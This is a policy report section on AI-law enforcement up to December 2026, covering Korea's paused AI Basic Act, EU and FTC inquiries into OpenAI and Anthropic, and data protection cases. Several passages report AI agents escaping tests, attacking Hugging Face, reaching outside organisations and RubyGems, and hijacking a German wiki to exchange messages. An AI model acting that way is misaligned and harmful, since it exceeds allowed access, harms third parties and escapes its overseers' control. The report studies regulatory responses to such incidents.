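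## How have AI regulators used these powers so far?

By early December 2026, regulators had used the new AI laws mainly to ask companies questions. South Korea had suspended most enforcement of its Act, and the European Commission had demanded information but not opened a formal investigation. Privacy and consumer protection agencies had done much more under older laws.

### South Korea's suspension

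The science ministry promised not to carry out fact-finding investigations or impose fines for at least a year after the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It made an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or grave violations of human rights. No investigation or fine under the Act was publicly known by early December.

The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government on 8 December to extend the suspension (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*). The federation argues that the transparency duty is unclear and that the ministry has still not finalised its notice on what operators of high-impact AI should do. One developer told the federation that a company might build its systems around the provisional rules and then have to rebuild them.

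The complaint about transparency is stronger because the ministry can fine a company at once for breaking the transparency duty, but not for having a poor risk management plan.

김 also cites a survey of 101 start-ups in which only 2% had a plan to comply with the Act and were preparing. But the results came out in January, so they are poor evidence of how ready companies were in December. Some of the start-ups may have needed no plan because they had no high-impact AI. A longer suspension could also give companies less reason to prepare.

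The ministry has also been reviewing the law. *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026) describes the draft proposals of a study group that met for about eight months. The group considered more than 1,000 enquiries, about three a day, to the Act's help desk, which an industry association runs. The total doesn't show how many were about high-impact AI.

The study group wants to clarify who counts as a developer, an AI-using operator or a user, which could settle whether a bank's in-house loan-screening system falls under the Act. It also wants to keep regulation to a minimum, partly because AI services have caused no notable problems. That reason isn't very convincing, because the ministry carried out no investigations during the year. The group did not discuss an extension, and the ministry had not decided on one.

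New duties look unlikely in the near future. South Korea's presidential AI committee decided in November that the government should clarify existing rules for companies before adding to them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in AI bills, as members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. The committee would still support quick legislation if AI misuse posed a real danger to people's lives or basic rights and existing laws could not deal with it.

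The ministry could also resume investigations while continuing to suspend fines, as its first draft decree proposed. It would then learn how banks and employers use AI before deciding how strictly to enforce the law.

### Korea's privacy commission did not wait

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had been checking AI services for years under the country's data protection law. In a review that ended in March 2024, it examined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. It found, among other things, that some did not tell users clearly enough that staff might read their conversations. The commission recommended changes, which it could do without first proving a breach.

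The commission moved faster with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in South Korea in January 2025. It sent the company questions late that month. On 15 February DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads, although existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek made changes, and downloads resumed a few days later.

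DeepSeek had a good reason to cooperate, because the privacy commission can impose fines based on a company's turnover. In August 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

The privacy commission's powers don't replace the AI Basic Act, however. The commission can check whether a lender collected an applicant's data lawfully, but a lender that handles data properly can still use a model that makes bad decisions. Since March 2024, Korean data protection law has let people object to some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. These rights don't help much if a loan officer approves every score without looking at the file, because the lender can argue that the decision was not fully automated.

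### What has the EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic?

The European Commission began with informal contact, moved on to formal requests and, according to press reports, was preparing investigations:

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model | Voluntary |
| 31 July 2026 | Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents | Informal contact |
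| August 2026 | Questions to more than 30 AI companies | Formal requests |
| October 2026 | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Formal requests |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Investigations of both companies | Press report of a plan |

The Commission wanted access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It could not compel access at the time because its powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the July talks two days earlier.

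*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent its first information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

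The October requests followed two incidents that the companies disclosed in July: the attack on Hugging Face, and one in which Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

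Legally, this was a preliminary step, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) fairly called it an investigation in the everyday sense. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could start in December or January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There was no public record of a compulsory model evaluation, an inspection or a fine under the Commission's new powers.

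The Commission could take years to impose a fine. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening proceedings. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date.

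The Commission's ability to enforce the rules is also limited, because models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### Two incidents with missing or late reports

In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. The agents posted about 18,000 times over two months and used the site to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company disclosed the incident.

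OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU code of practice sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But it is unclear whether this counted as a serious incident, and nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused such harm. In Euronews (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier stressed that reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

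In another case, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report. That acknowledgement makes this look like an easier case than Hugging Face. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May, although the reporting duty already applied.

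Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, so a regulator that relied only on companies' reports would have learned of it later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces three other channels: a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies, a form for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model.

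### Does the research exemption cover escaped models?

Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act applies to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, because they happened during testing. *Recital 25* explains the Act's exemptions for AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and for product-oriented research, testing and development before the AI goes on the market or into service.

OpenAI has a decent argument under the second exemption because it has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

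The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This view makes good sense for a model that later goes on sale, because a provider cannot assess the model's risks properly if it ignores what happened in testing, but it is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market.

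The Commission has at least three ways to answer the exemption:

- Article 2 of the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.
- A company may put a model into service by using it for its own work, such as writing code. The exemption would then no longer apply, but this argument does not help if the company was only testing the model.
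- The Commission could focus on the company's other models. If OpenAI's safety procedures failed to contain one model, the Commission could ask whether the same procedures are adequate for the models it sells in the EU.

The last approach seems the most promising because it does not depend on classifying the escaped model. It also fits the code of practice that both companies signed, which requires them to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests in Soares that regulators could, for example, restrict a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem.

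If the courts accept the broad reading of the exemption, a company could avoid the Act's duties for the very models it considers too dangerous to sell. Legislators wanted to protect research, but they probably did not mean to protect a test that breaks into another company's computers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law is adequate and the AI Office mainly needs political support, money and expertise.

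### European data protection cases

Data protection authorities in Europe have gone much further than the AI Office. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

The fine was less successful than the emergency order, which had changed the service within a month. The Garante took 20 months to impose the €15 million penalty, in December 2024. A Rome court suspended it the following March and annulled it in March 2026.

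| Case | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Emergency order in 2023, €15 million fine in 2024 | OpenAI changed the service, and a court annulled the fine |
| Grok, Ireland | Went to court in 2024 to stop X from training AI on Europeans' posts | X agreed not to use the disputed data, and the case ended without a ruling |
| Clearview AI, United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine in 2022 | One tribunal overturned the fine, and a higher one largely sided with the regulator in 2025 |

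Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it found online. Its British case was mostly about whether UK law applied to a foreign company that sold its service to foreign police forces. The courts were still considering that question three years after the fine. A similar dispute could delay an AI Office case against a developer in California.

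The most important ruling for lenders came from the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Where EU law allows such a decision, the applicant can usually ask for human review and can contest the result.

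In February 2025 the Court added that a person refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check must receive a meaningful explanation of how the company used their data. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Under these rulings, EU borrowers can already demand an explanation and challenge a refusal, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't begin until December 2027. But each borrower has to know about these rights and use them, whereas a regulator enforcing the Act could require the lender to fix the model for everybody.

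### American subpoenas

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the demands.

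These civil investigative demands are a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an anonymous source's account that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials would make sense, because a company that advertises its models as safe when it knows they are not may be deceiving customers. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

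The FTC does not have to show that a model was on the market when it escaped, so it avoids the EU's argument about the research exemption. But it must show that a company either misled consumers in a way that mattered to them or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. An attack on Hugging Face's servers might not meet that test unless it put users' data at risk.

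The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that restricts what the company does. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using unreliable facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the software wrongly flagged. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. For a company that depends on its AI, a ban like that would be far worse than a modest fine.

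### Do regulators have enough staff?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Much of the AI Office works on other things, such as promoting the use of AI, so the closest comparison is with the safety unit, which would have to grow roughly fourfold.

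If half of a 40-person unit worked full time on evaluating models, and each evaluation took five people three months, the unit could complete about 16 evaluations a year. With more than 30 companies to cover, it could evaluate each one about once every two years, and many of them release several models in that time.

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the AI Office's scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. These experts can help, but most have other jobs, usually at universities, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

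The AI Office's budget is harder to judge, because the roughly €46.5 million the Commission set aside to launch it in 2024 covered far more than enforcement. The AI Office can recover costs from operators that break the rules, and the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation allows member states to let their authorities do the same. This is fair to taxpayers, but an authority must hire and pay its investigators long before it recovers anything, and it gets nothing back if the operator complied.

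EU countries had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Almost a year later, the European Commission was still reminding countries that enforcement depended on naming these authorities and giving them adequate resources. The delay probably matters less for banks, which already have financial supervisors, than for employers that use recruitment software.

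Enforcement can also provoke threats of retaliation from other governments. After the EU fined Google about $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. If the Commission expects fines to lead to tariffs, it may prefer to keep sending companies questions instead of fining them.

### Too much burden or too little protection?

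Companies complain that AI laws impose a lot of paperwork without making clear what they must do. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, calls the Korean duties on high-impact AI "process-heavy". It recommends that each ministry set measurable results for AI in its own field and that a national standards institute design the tests. It also recommends limiting the ministry's demands for data to what is strictly necessary to check compliance.

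The limit on data demands is sensible. Replacing plans with measurable results could work for lending, where a regulator can recheck a sample of refusals, but it would be much harder where nobody agrees on how to measure the harm.

The companies' strongest evidence is that the Korean notice was still unfinished almost eleven months after the Act took effect. A large bank can pay lawyers to work around that uncertainty, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. The companies have much less evidence on the cost of complying. The start-up survey measured preparation, and the number of help-desk enquiries does not show how much anyone spent on compliance.

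Companies also argue that an investigation can hurt them even if it finds nothing. The FTC's demand for testimony reached Anthropic on the day it presented its planned share sale to investors. According to Curi, Anthropic has said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models. The concern is reasonable, especially for a small firm that could lose its only large customer, although this prediction comes from a company under investigation.

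Regulators could reduce the damage by keeping early inquiries confidential and publicising only violations they have established. They shouldn't give up publicity altogether, because the American workplace safety study found that a press release about one employer's fine improved compliance at others.

Other critics think the laws are too weak and too slow. Their argument about fines is strong for South Korea, where the maximum is tiny, and weaker for the EU. But even a large maximum won't deter companies much until regulators show they will use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls the Commission's information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

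Delay can also harm people. The invented lender wrongly refuses 360 people a month, so it would wrongly refuse 5,760 over the EU's sixteen-month postponement. Nobody knows how many of those refusals the new rules would have prevented, but even one in ten would be 576 people at this one lender.

The critics' best argument is that the laws offer little to people whom AI has already harmed. Even if the ministry fined a lender the maximum, an applicant wrongly refused a loan would receive none of the money. 김 reports that Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the Korean parliament's research service, told the November seminar in Seoul that the AI Basic Act does not adequately address compensation. Jeong suggested linking the Act to existing liability law and insurance, but also warned against adding rules without first studying their costs.

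The EU has only partly filled this gap. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a faulty AI medical device could use the directive to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant who lost a home because of a wrongful loan refusal could not use it. That person would have to sue the lender under data protection, discrimination or national law, and would first need to find out that the model had made a mistake.
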